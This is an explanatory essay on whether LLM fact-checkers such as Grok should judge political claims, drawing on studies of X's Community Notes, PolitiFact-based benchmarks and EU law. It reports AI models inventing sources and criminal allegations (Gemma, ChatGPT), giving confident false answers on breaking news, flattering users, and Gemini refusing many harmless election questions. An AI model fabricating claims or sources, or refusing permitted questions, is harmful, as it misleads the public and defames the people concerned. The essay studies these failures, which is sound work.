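# Should LLM-Based Fact-Checking Be Used for Political News?

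## What LLM fact-checkers are and where they meet political news

A fact-check is a published judgement, with evidence, on whether a factual claim is accurate. Journalists have written fact-checks for decades, and large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, now produce similar text. An LLM fact-checker is a system that uses an LLM to judge whether a claim is accurate and explain why. Its verdict is the label it gives the claim, such as true, false, half true or not enough information. People ask these systems about political claims every day, on their phones and in public threads, and the systems also write many of the correction notes on the social media platform X.

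### How a professional makes a fact-check

PolitiFact, a US newsroom owned by the nonprofit Poynter Institute, has described its method in detail, and much of the research on LLM fact-checkers uses its ratings as the benchmark. Its journalists start by choosing a claim from speeches, transcripts, campaign brochures, television or social media. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists the questions they ask about a statement: whether it rests on a verifiable fact, whether it seems misleading, whether it matters, whether other people will repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. They do not check opinions. They try to pick claims from both Democrats and Republicans without keeping count, and they check the party in power more often.

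Then a reporter gathers evidence by finding data, contacting the speaker and interviewing experts on the record. The reporter drafts the article and recommends a rating on a six-step scale that runs from True through Half True to "Pants on Fire". According to PolitiFact, a panel of at least three editors then decides the rating based on the information available when the speaker made the statement. The published article lists its sources so that readers can judge whether they agree.

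Editors use a good deal of discretion in fact-checking, from choosing which claims to check to deciding between Half True and Mostly False. Researchers score automated fact-checkers against human verdicts like these, called reference verdicts, so the editors' discretion affects the scores.

### One claim, three sources of evidence

Suppose a governor posts that unemployment in her state has halved since she took office, and a reader asks a chatbot whether that is true. The reader, not an editor, has chosen which claim to check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier software split the rest of the work among separate components that detected claims, retrieved evidence and assigned a label. An LLM can do all of it in one go. The source of the evidence matters most, and there are three possibilities.

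A model with no tools answers from what it learned in training. For the governor's claim, it may give an unemployment figure that was correct when training ended, without indicating that newer figures exist. The Columbia Journalism Review found an example of this kind of error among AI-written notes on X. One draft described a September 2025 incident as happening "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", although Trump was then nearly eight months into his second term. Outdated training data is the most likely cause, and the draft made the mistake despite citing ABC News. Human raters voted against showing the note.

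With web search, the system turns the question into a query and copies text from some of the results into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from that text as well as from memory. For the governor's claim, the text may come from the latest labour statistics or from her own press release. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published its own checks on them. The chatbots gave wrong answers at both stages, but some answered correctly the second time and cited Full Fact's article, so they were relaying a fact-check that a human had already written.

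Curated retrieval gives the model material from a vetted collection instead of the open web. DeVerna and colleagues built a collection of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, each with PolitiFact's verdict attached. For each claim they tested, software found the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning and added them to the model's input. This raised scores by far more than the gap between different companies' models. But the collection included the article on the claim being tested, so the task was closer to finding the right summary and reading it correctly than to working out the answer. This is still useful because politicians repeat claims that have already been checked, but it would help much less with new ones.

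The model then gives its verdict and reasons together, with no panel of editors in between. In experiments, researchers fix the labels beforehand. DeVerna and colleagues gave their models PolitiFact's six, plus "Not Enough Information" so that a model could abstain. In ordinary use, the answer is a short paragraph that someone has to interpret as a verdict. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used a second LLM to classify the replies that Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave on 24,439 posts that users had questioned in January and February 2026. It classified the replies as "true" for 40.0% of the posts, "false" for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%; for the remaining 2.1%, Grok gave no verdict.

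Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. PolitiFact, by contrast, lists its sources. When Grok checks a claim, no one calls the politician's office to ask which figures the politician meant.

### Four kinds of use

Much of the argument about LLM fact-checking lumps together uses that have little in common besides the model. When someone asks a chatbot a question privately, only that person reads the answer, and they can ask again or demand sources. A mistake reaches one reader, but because the exchange isn't public, no one else can correct it.

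Some bots reply in public. On X, anyone can tag Grok beneath a post and ask whether the post is true, and the answer appears in the thread. The median reply in Wack and Warren's data took 59 seconds. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a random sample of 169,137 such exchanges from 7 March 2025, when Grok joined X's threads, to late May. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the prompts, and 38.0% of the exchanges touched on politics, more than on any other subject. Of the users, 76.8% called on Grok just once. Most replies reached only a small audience, although a reply under a famous politician's post can reach a large one.

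An AI note writer is an automated account that submits Community Notes, the short corrections that X users write and rate. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these writers, which their team at X's parent company built. Posts enter its queue when users request a note or ask Grok whether a post is true. A model then estimates which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft up to three notes apiece, or none if the post needs no context or good sources are lacking. Filters discard weak drafts, the best go to human raters, and the software deletes notes that get poor ratings. Raters see that each note is labeled as AI-generated.

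X's rules limit what such a writer can tell the public. Wack and Warren's audit of the scoring code confirmed that only notes calling a post misleading are eligible for display. If the governor's claim about unemployment is correct, Grok can say so in a reply, but no Community Note confirming it can appear under her post, even if raters rate the note helpful.

Fact-checking newsrooms usually leave verdicts to people rather than software. Full Fact's software goes through more than 300,000 sentences each weekday from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records, according to the newsletter News Machines. An AI system ranks the claims by how much they deserve a check, favouring specific, measurable ones that affect many people. Another tool makes about 10 million sentence comparisons a day to catch politicians and newspapers repeating claims that Full Fact has already checked,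 and finds a few dozen real matches. Full Fact does not use the software to judge whether claims are true, and its journalists write every article. By the strict definition this is not an LLM fact-checker, and its good record is little evidence of how well a chatbot would judge the same claims.

Other newsrooms use the models for more of the work. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 fact-checkers from member organisations of the International Fact-Checking Network, which vets its members for non-partisanship and transparency. The fact-checkers reported using AI to transcribe, summarise, gather evidence and find earlier checks of the same claim. They had also encountered fabricated citations and fluent but misleading answers, and many wanted AI to assist, with a person looking at every note before it went out.

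### Measuring the errors

An LLM fact-checker can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it marks an accurate claim as false, and a miss occurs when it marks a false claim as true or leaves it unmarked. The table shows an invented test on ten claims.

| Claims | Reference verdict | Machine's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | False | False | Correct |
| 4 | False | True | Miss |
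| 5, 6 | True | False | False alarm |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | True | True | Correct |

The base rate is the share of checked claims that are false, here four in ten. Precision is the share of claims marked false that are actually false. The machine marked five claims false and was right about three, so its precision is 60%. It found three of the four false claims, or 75%.

The F1 score is twice the product of those two figures, divided by their sum, which gives 0.67 for the label "false". For the label "true" it is 0.73, since four of the five claims marked true were accurate and the machine found four of the six accurate claims. Macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, 0.70 in this case. Because every label counts equally, a machine cannot score well by handling only the common ones. If only one claim in ten were false, a machine that always answered "true"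 would be right 90% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.47.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The same machine catches three in four false claims and wrongly marks one in three accurate claims as false. Given 100 claims of which only four are false, it catches three of them and raises 32 false alarms, so its precision drops from 60% to about 9%.

This matters for political claims because the archives used in most tests contain an unusual mix of true and false claims. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true", as one would expect when journalists look for statements that sound wrong. Of the posts that users questioned on X and that Grok answered clearly, Grok rated 51.4% "true". That share is only an estimate because it relies on a machine's verdicts, but it barely changed, to 50.2%, when Wack and Warren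 used a different AI system's verdicts as the reference on a sample of 600 queries. Precision measured on an archive is therefore likely to overstate the precision of a bot that answers whatever people ask.

### How political news got here

Social media platforms first turned to professionals for help with false posts. Meta paid outside organisations to check content on Facebook and Instagram but exempted statements by politicians, as PolitiFact, one of its partners, has pointed out. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace the programme with notes written by users, starting in the United States, as the Associated Press reported that day in *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). The American programme formally ended on 7 April. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in a post quoted by PPC Land that from then on there would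 be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers".

X was moving towards automation in the same months. Grok began answering in threads in March 2025, and X announced AI note writers in July and admitted the first one on 2 September. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes, according to the news site Indicator. Miller and colleagues put their own writer's share alone at 52% for most of June.

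The requests to bots are harder to count. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to find every English-language fact-checking request that X users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine with its own bot on the platform. The February 2026 version of their preprint counted 1,671,841 requests, and the latest version, from September 2026, counted 1,555,275, as cited by Wack and Warren. In the February version, the requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues found 17.8% for verification, probably because the two teams defined the category differently. Some users also tag the bot to mock the person who posted rather than to ask a sincere question, and the LLM that coded Wack and Warren's sample classed 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question.

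The habit has lasted beyond that first year. Wack and Warren's 47,899 queries were a 10% sample, which implies that users made nearly half a million requests in the first two months of 2026 using just a few stock phrases such as "is this true". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ found that mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million in a day when war with Iran began on 28 February, and many of those users wanted Grok to check claims about the fighting. A few days later X's owner, Elon Musk, urged people to use Grok to fact-check any post.

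There are three main positions on how LLMs should be used now to check political claims. Supporters of open public use would let anyone ask an LLM to check a claim, and would let the verdict appear privately or publicly without a person approving it first. Supporters of human control would let LLMs find claims, gather evidence and draft corrections, but have people decide what to publish. Supporters of restriction would allow LLM verdicts on political claims only in research settings (archived claims, private trial runs and studies with consenting participants).

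## The case for open public use

Supporters of open public use start from a shortage of fact-checks. Few of them state every step of the argument, but put together it runs like this:

1. False political claims appear faster than people can check them, so most never get a check.
2. A correction does little once most readers have already seen the claim.
3. A language model answers within seconds or minutes, in many languages, at almost no cost per question.
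4. For most of the claims people wonder about, the realistic alternative to a model's answer is therefore no check at all.

Supporters of open public use conclude that people should be free to ask LLMs to check political news, and that an LLM can do good without matching a professional fact-checker, as long as it leaves readers better informed than they would be with no fact-check.

### Who argues for it

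The most direct statement from an advocacy group is the R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI*. The institute argues that newsrooms can verify only a fraction of public statements, and that AI cuts the cost of a check so far that users may soon have personal fact-checking agents. It wants very little regulation. It regards a model's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, opposes laws that would make companies reveal how their models work, and expects users to leave a slanted model for a competitor. These positions fit its mission of supporting free markets and limited government, as stated on its *About R Street* page. Yet the institute calls a "human-in-the-loop" system the ideal, with AI handling the scale and people supplying the nuance, and it does not claim that an unreviewed verdict is as good as a reviewed one.

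X has a commercial interest in open public use, since Elon Musk, who promotes Grok as a fact-checker, controls both the platform and the company that develops the bot. X's Community Notes team has built a narrower system in which human raters must approve AI-written notes before the public sees them, so its work supports automating the drafting.

Some academics also defend wide use, with reservations. David Rand, a Cornell professor who helped count fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, told The Wall Street Journal that most evaluations he has seen suggest commercial models give "pretty good" information. He warned that the models also try to please the user, and that a company could instruct its model to be less than accurate or neutral. Rand has a professional stake, because his team builds "debunkbots", free chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories, and has put versions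 on the social network Bluesky that assess any post a user tags. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), argues that LLMs in general "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media had moved it towards the public. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, reports that AI labels discouraged Republicans from engaging with false posts more reliably than fact-checkers' labels did, although her experiment tested the labels and not the accuracy of any checker.

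### Too many claims, checked too late

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a multilingual test of LLM fact-checkers, cites a 2021 estimate that more than 400 organisations worldwide produce about 110,000 fact-checks a year, or about 300 a day. Based on Wack and Warren's sample, users sent Grok about 8,000 requests a day in early 2026. Some of those requests are duplicates or jokes, but even a quarter of them would be several times the world's daily output of professional fact-checks.

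In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterms. They found fact-checks for 63 of them, or 47%. The median fact-check came four days after the rumour first appeared, and by the time it came out people had already shared, on average, 79% of the posts about the rumour. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about obstacles to voting.

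Actual coverage was probably somewhat higher, because a check counted only if it appeared in Google's first ten results, used the term "fact-check" and came from an outlet with a good rating for credibility and lack of bias. But the United States has more active fact-checking organisations than any other country, so coverage of most other elections is probably lower.

Corrections do more when they come early. Martin Saveski of the University of Washington, who worked on a study of how Community Notes affect the spread of posts, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the sooner a note appears, the better its chances of reducing further engagement. Bobek and colleagues found that in the spring of 2025 Grok's median reply took 2.68 minutes, but the median request to verify something came about six hours after the post. The typical displayed Community Note took 21 hours. *Facts are Harder Than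 Opinions* cites research that false information can collect 95% of its views within 24 hours, so an answer at six hours can still reach people before they see the post, while a note at 21 hours mostly comes too late.

The evidence on languages is less favourable to open public use. Bobek and colleagues found that 51.1% of prompts to Grok were in languages other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, while Community Notes lean heavily towards English. But *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* found that the models of its time were significantly weaker in under-represented languages, which are also the languages where human fact-checks are likely to be scarcest. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

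### How often the alternative is nothing

Wack and Warren provide the best numbers for the claim that the alternative to an LLM fact-check is usually no check. From their sample of requests to Grok, they excluded those about deleted posts. They also excluded those about replies, because Community Notes contributors rarely annotate replies. That left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They then matched each post against every Community Note in X's data release of 1 October 2026, by which time contributors had had at least seven months to respond.

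| Posts that users questioned | Number | Any note written | Note displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29,294 | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| Grok judged true | 9,785 | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Grok judged false | 9,257 | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Politics and government | 4,378 | 20.2% | 2.7% |

Only 968 of the posts carried a displayed note. Grok answered 30,390 of the requests, about thirty times the number of posts with a note. Even among the most-liked fifth of the posts, only 6.2% had a displayed note. Only 55 of the 968 posts showed a note before the first user asked Grok, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that first request.

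Contributors wrote notes on political posts more often than on the average post, yet X displayed fewer of them. In their 2025 data, Bobek and colleagues also found that a political post had about 29% lower odds of getting a displayed note than a comparable post on another subject. The likely reason is that raters who usually disagree find it hardest to agree on partisan subjects. Someone who wants a political claim checked is therefore especially likely to find no note under the post.

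The ratio of thirty Grok answers to one note overstates Grok's contribution, though. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views and no likes, while a displayed note appears under the post for everyone who sees it. The middle fifth of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a median of 4,394 likes, so one note there could reach far more people than thirty typical replies. Grok mostly informs the person who asked, and leaves other readers of the post about as uninformed as before.

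### Confirming what is true

Wack and Warren are mainly concerned with people who doubt things that are true. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. If that is roughly right, about half of the people who ask are doubting something accurate and need confirmation.

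Newsrooms rarely give "true" verdicts. Among the 26 professional organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. The one outlier, Wisconsin Watch, answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its checks came out true. The low share elsewhere is therefore probably due to how newsrooms choose claims rather than difficulty in confirming them.

On Community Notes the obstacle is the rule that keeps confirming notes from display. X used to give ratings-based statuses to notes saying that a post was accurate, but paused them in March 2022 because raters often answered that the post didn't need a note. It later resumed them without letting such notes qualify as helpful, though its documentation says that it plans to. Contributors write confirming notes anyway. They wrote 2,981 of them on 1,557 of the questioned posts, and 60.6% of the ratings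 on these notes were "helpful", against 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. X displayed none of them. (Across the whole programme, confirming notes do slightly worse with raters than the others, so the 60.6% may be peculiar to posts that people have openly questioned.)

AI note writers make the imbalance worse. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined seven months of data up to March 2026 and found that all 31,464 AI-written notes labeled the post misleading, because X's interface gives automated accounts no other option. About 18% of human-written notes labeled the post accurate. As AI accounts write a growing share of the notes, a smaller share will label posts accurate.

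That leaves chatbots such as Grok as the only widely used checkers that regularly tell a doubter that a claim is correct. Wack and Warren want X to test displaying notes that confirm a claim, provided they meet the usual standards of evidence and agreement, and they ask whether fact-checkers could take on claims that readers doubt. With either change, people would still decide the verdict. Wack and Warren don't infer that people should rely on Grok, and their finding supports open use only as long as X and fact-checkers don't make those changes.

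### What an unreliable answer is worth

The main objection to this whole argument is that coverage is only as useful as the answers are accurate. The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own verdicts, so if Grok wrongly confirmed false posts, some of the "doubted truths" are falsehoods that readers were right to doubt. Fewer than a third of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers had no direct way to check.

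Wack and Warren cross-checked Grok's verdicts with a second AI system, Perplexity. Where Perplexity reached a clear judgement, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This means it rated as accurate about one in five of the posts that Grok called false. When Grok wrongly calls an accurate post false, its verdict reinforces the mistaken doubts of people who already disbelieved the post. Wack and Warren also point out that two models can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement overstates how often they are right.

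Defenders reply that an LLM's answer should be compared with having no answer, and simple arithmetic supports them at first. Suppose 51 of 100 questioned posts are accurate. A reader who disbelieves them all is wrong about 51, and one who believes them all is wrong about 49. If both instead follow a checker that is right 80% of the time, each is wrong about 20. By this count, a checker only has to be right slightly more than half the time to help. In a test by Renault and colleagues, Grok-3, an older model, agreed with a hired fact-checker 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time.

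But many people who ask have not made up their minds. Without an answer, they believe nothing false about the 100 posts. With the same checker, they gain 80 correct beliefs and 20 mistaken ones, and whether that leaves them better off depends on what the mistakes are about. A wrong belief about a governor's unemployment record does less harm than a wrong belief about where to vote. The case for using the checker is stronger for readers who already lean one way than for the undecided.

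Missing sources are easier to fix. Every AI-written Community Note in the R Street Institute's data included at least one link, so LLM-based systems can cite evidence when their operators require it. A chatbot could also cite evidence in its replies.

The case is harder to make for breaking news. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) thinks Grok may be more right than wrong across many requests, but strongly advises against trusting it for a single check on a fast-moving story or conflict footage. He names three events about which Grok gave false information with confidence: the US strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach. The R Street Institute concedes that authoritative sources often don't exist yet at such moments. Human fact-checkers haven't published anything yet either, so the argument from scarcity applies most strongly when a model has the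 least reliable evidence to retrieve. That argument works better for claims that anyone could settle from public records but that no newsroom has had time to check.

Grok may also be weakening the alternatives. Indicator reported on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch to project participation in Community Notes without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. If people ask Grok instead of writing notes, some of the missing checks are due to Grok.

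Three months is a short baseline, and anything else that changed on X at the time would look like an effect of Grok. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether anyone requested a note on it, but they compared posts with one another, so they could not have detected a decline across the whole programme. Wack and Warren's sample puts a rough limit on how much such a decline would matter. Even if Grok had halved the number of displayed notes, about 93% of the questioned posts would have had no note without Grok.

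## The case for keeping them in research settings

Supporters of restriction would let researchers test LLMs on political claims freely, but would not let the models give verdicts to the public. Grok would decline if someone tagged it under a governor's post to ask whether the post was true, and a chatbot would decline the same question in private. The strictest version would also stop AI accounts from submitting Community Notes, even though human raters vet the notes. Full Fact's software could stay in use, since it finds claims for journalists and gives no verdicts.

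Supporters of keeping LLM fact-checkers in research settings give four reasons. Nobody knows how accurate LLMs are on new political claims, as opposed to archived ones. Some of the people affected by their mistakes never agreed to take part in a trial. An election happens once, and nobody can take back a wrong verdict after the vote. Finally, companies and regulators have no agreed test for when a system is ready. Supporters of restriction therefore put the burden of proof on whoever releases the system, much as regulators do with a new drug, while supporters of open use compare an LLM's answer with no answer at all.

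### Who argues for it

Few people openly argue that LLM-based fact-checkers should stay in research settings. Researchers who build and test fact-checking systems have backed parts of this position, and a politician has used the strongest language.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already checked, each with questions, answers from the web and a verdict, so that other teams can train and score automated checkers. Its ethics statement says the datasets and models are "not intended for truth-telling" and gives automated content moderation as an example of a use the researchers don't want. They explain that the labels reflect only the evidence their annotators found, and the biases of the annotators, the journalists and the search engine. The statement covers one dataset and a few small models from 2023,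 and the researchers don't argue that nobody should ever deploy a fact-checker. But other teams have since used the dataset to compare much stronger systems, and by its makers' account a good score on it doesn't make a system fit to tell the public what is true.

For *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and recorded who was supposed to use each system and how. Although 82 of the papers presented their work as a way to limit misinformation, 56% described the use only vaguely. Another 22% aimed to automate fact-checking completely. Only 8% presented their systems as a way to learn about language or misinformation rather than as tools for use. Even where the intended use was clear, only 18% of the accounts cited earlier work to show that it would be effective.

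Those figures support the case for restriction because they suggest that many researchers in the field were promising public benefits they had not tested. But Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend that researchers name the intended users, explain how those people would use a system and test whether it works for them. They also want more systems designed for ordinary social media users, who would have no access to them under a research-only rule.

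DeVerna and several co-authors have urged caution in two papers, without proposing a ban in either. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), an experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, they wrote that a thorough analysis was necessary "before deploying models in the wild" and called for policies to prevent unintended harm. They also warned against generalising from one version of ChatGPT and a single prompt. In a later test of 15 models, DeVerna and colleagues called for caution when everyday users check political claims with commercial chatbots, and doubted that more capable models alone would solve the problem. They recommended better web search that prioritises high-quality fact-checks.

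In a 2025 press release from her office, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told Google: "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." She was objecting to false statements about herself and other conservatives, and her demand would cover far more than political fact-checking.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

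Blackburn complained about Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download and run. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. At a Senate hearing in late 2025, she questioned a Google vice-president, Markham Erickson, about invented news stories in which Gemma linked her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse allegations. Erickson replied that such "hallucinations" were a known problem that Google was working to reduce. Blackburn also wrote to Google that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, invented a story of misconduct during a 1987 election campaign.

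On 31 October Google announced on X that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. According to VentureBeat, the company said that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions and that it wanted to prevent confusion. It described the Gemma models as "not meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". The announcement didn't directly mention the senator's complaint (eWeek, *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim*, 2025), but it came so soon afterwards that the complaint very probably prompted it.

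Gemma was not a fact-checker, but asking it whether anyone has accused a politician of a crime amounts to asking for a fact-check. Google had already reserved the model for developers and researchers, so the case is a small test of a research-only rule. Users only had to declare that they were developers, and people who weren't developers got in anyway. After Google removed the model from the website, developers could still reach it through the company's programming interface. Blackburn complained in her second letter that developers had already built copies into hundreds of applications that Google didn't control.

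The withdrawal didn't last long either. Google released the next version, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026, and its two larger models were available in AI Studio immediately, as The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reported. By then developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants.

Blackburn also noticed that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, produced no false allegations when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. One question is weak evidence, but the result counts against a research-only rule, because the model meant for developers and researchers was the less reliable one in this case. Restricting public access to Gemini while leaving Gemma free to download would have made matters worse.

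### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is right about archives. The claims in *AVeriTeC* date from 2020 and 2021, and the PolitiFact claims that DeVerna and colleagues used stop in October 2024. A newer model may have read the published fact-checks during training, so nobody can tell how much it worked out and how much it remembered. Archives also supply evidence that a new rumour lacks. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), the best of seven systems labelled 75.2% of 500 archived claims correctly, and the dataset offered such systems about 1,000 web articles for each claim. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 53.2% with no evidence. Current models would probably do better, but their scores would be weaker evidence of how well they check new claims, because the answers have been online for about five years.

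Calling the accuracy of LLM fact-checking "unknown" is still an overstatement for ordinary claims. Grok's rates of agreement with hired fact-checkers and with Perplexity are rough measures, but they make it unlikely that current systems are so inaccurate that most people would do better to ignore them. The premise that accuracy is unknown is much better supported for breaking news.

Lack of consent is a stronger reason to restrict public replies than private answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a claim has chosen to do so, though perhaps without knowing how often it fails. The people who scroll past Grok's reply in a thread haven't chosen anything, and neither has the governor whose accurate unemployment figure Grok calls false. Researchers had paid little attention to this difference. In the papers that Schlichtkrull and colleagues read, the people whose claims a system would judge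 were also its intended users in only 8% of the clear accounts. Human fact-checkers don't ask politicians for permission either, but a speaker whom PolitiFact checks at least gets a call first and knows which newsroom to ask for a correction.

The finality of elections supports both sides of the argument, because it makes wrong verdicts and missing ones more harmful. If a bot wrongly confirms a false rumour about polling hours on the night before a vote, a correction two days later is useless. A false rumour that nobody checks does the same damage, and in the 2022 US midterms fact-checkers left most rumours about obstacles to voting unchecked. Deciding which is worse requires knowing the error rates on new claims, which is the issue in the first premise.

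The best-supported premise is that no agreed test exists. *AVeriTeC* scores a system by how closely the wording of its questions and answers matches that of the reference ones. When the paper compared two groups of human annotators this way, the match was only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its simple baseline system scored 0.21, although the baseline's low score more often came from wrong evidence and the annotators' more often came from different wording. The method could hardly distinguish a weak system from competent people, and *AVeriTeC* recommends human evaluation as more reliable.

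Scoring only the verdicts has a different flaw. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, it correctly labelled the claim as supported but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that doesn't exist. Its answer would count as a success if only the label were scored, even though a reader who repeated the evidence would be spreading a falsehood.

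Regulators haven't filled the gap. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards behind the EU's AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026. The first standard, published that month, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems and doesn't limit how many accurate political claims a checker may call false. Any such limit would also have to allow for disagreement among professionals, because human fact-checkers would fail a test that demanded more agreement than they reach with each other.

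### What research settings can't show

Laboratory studies can uncover real problems without misleading the public. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 US adults discuss political headlines with chatbots configured to lean left or right. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search, and participants rated their trust in the headlines before and after the discussion. Wrong and inconclusive verdicts changed their trust, as did correct ones. A company that discovered this on its own platform would have misled its users in the process.

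But in the study by He and colleagues, the researchers chose the headlines and required every participant to talk to the bot. On X, users choose which posts to check, and strangers can read the exchanges. Much of what researchers know about this behaviour, including how often people doubt accurate posts, comes from logs of public use, which wouldn't exist if companies had kept the bots private.

Supporters of restriction can reply that the chance to study a harm is a poor reason to cause it, and that a private trial can use real posts from the live platform. This reply is convincing for measuring accuracy, but much weaker for studying how people adapt to the bot. Once campaign staff know which websites a bot relies on, some will try to get their own version of events onto those sites, but only if the bot's answers matter to someone.

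A second objection is that people will ask general chatbots anyway. DeVerna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that millions of users already relied on chatbots to verify claims, and treated this as a reason for urgent testing. This reliance doesn't show that the answers are good, but it affects what a restriction would achieve. Many people who could no longer ask a chatbot would turn to a search engine, whose results may also contain AI-written text, or rely on the opinion of whoever posted the claim.

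The objection is strongest against a ban that covers only products sold as fact-checkers. The makers of these products have a reason to invest in vetted evidence, citations and published error rates, while general chatbots, which may have none of these, would stay available. A workable restriction would have to cover any system that fact-checks political news, whatever its maker calls it.

### Could anyone enforce it?

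Restricting public bots is technically simple. One company runs Grok's account on X and could stop it from answering requests to verify political posts. X also decides which AI accounts may submit Community Notes. A rule for these systems would need very few operators to cooperate, although Elon Musk is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

Private chats are harder to restrict because a chatbot can help users reach a verdict without stating one. A chatbot that refuses to say whether the governor's claim about unemployment is true may still give the rate for each year of her term, and the user can calculate the change. To prevent this, a company would have to block ordinary questions about public statistics. Google has shown that a cruder restriction is possible. In 2024 it made Gemini decline many questions about elections, including plenty of harmless ones, and refer users to its search engine.

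A restriction could stop a large platform from building a model into its service, but nobody could enforce it against people who have already downloaded the model and run it on their laptops.

The law currently offers little help. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive law on AI, sorts systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and deception, but none covers a fact-checker that makes unintentional errors. The level below, "high risk", looks more relevant because it includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote.

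The high-risk category would probably not cover Grok or ChatGPT, because it depends on the provider's intended purpose. A provider will say that its chatbot informs people and leaves the vote to them. A checker that a campaign built to rebut its opponent would be easier to classify as high risk. Its provider would have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, but could then sell it.

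The high-risk rules for this category don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The French presidential election due in April 2027 will therefore take place without them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, so pressure to loosen them is likely to continue.

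Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Under the European Parliament's timeline, certain older systems that generate content have until 2 December 2026 to meet a related transparency rule. These duties help readers recognise when a verdict comes from a machine, but they don't limit what the verdict may contain.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law from 2022, may be more useful. It requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, such as those to elections, and the European Commission can fine platforms that don't. The Commission could in principle ask X to show how often Grok is wrong about political posts and what the company does about those errors before a vote. Grok would keep running, but this would partly address the complaint that nobody knows how accurate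 it is.

In the United States a legal ban would probably fail, because it would restrict speech based on its political subject, and courts strike down most such laws under the First Amendment. Companies could claim a right to publish the answers, and readers could claim a right to receive them. This limit also has a practical benefit, since a government with the power to license political fact-checkers could silence the ones that contradict it. Defamation law remains available to people like Blackburn, but it applies only after the damage is done, and only to false statements that harm someone's reputation.

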